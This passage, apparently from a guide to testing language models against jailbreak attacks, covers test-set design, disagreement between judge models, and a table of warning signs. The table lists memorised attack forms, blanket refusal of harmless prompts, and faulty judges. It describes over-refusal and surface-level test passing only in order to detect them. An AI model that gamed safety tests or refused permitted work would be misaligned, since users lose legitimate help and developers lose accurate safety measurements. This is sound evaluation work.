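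The test set needs two parts. One part should stay fixed so that the developer can compare versions of the model, which also requires keeping the same judge and the same number of answers per prompt. The other part should contain new prompts for each round of testing. Once a developer has used a failed test prompt to write training examples, that prompt belongs with the training data, and the developer should replace it in the test set.

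### Warning signs

A faulty judge is easy to miss because its scores can look plausible. Four of Franco's five judges each rated between 58% and 67% of the apparently successful attacks as harmful, while the fifth rated only 20% as harmful. A developer who used only the fifth judge would have reported about a third as many successful attacks as one who used any of the others.

| Fault | What the numbers look like | How to check |
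|---|---|---|
| The model has memorised a form | Attack success is near zero at level 1 but much higher at levels 2 and 3. Refusals of harmless prompts in the trained form may also rise. | Put the same harmful and harmless requests into several new forms. |
| The model refuses everything | Attack success is near zero at every level, over-refusal is high and capability scores fall. | Read the answers to harmless prompts, and count empty replies separately. |
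| The judge is faulty | Attack success changes sharply when another judge scores the same answers, or the old checkpoint suddenly seems safe. | Have people label a random sample of both flagged and unflagged answers. |
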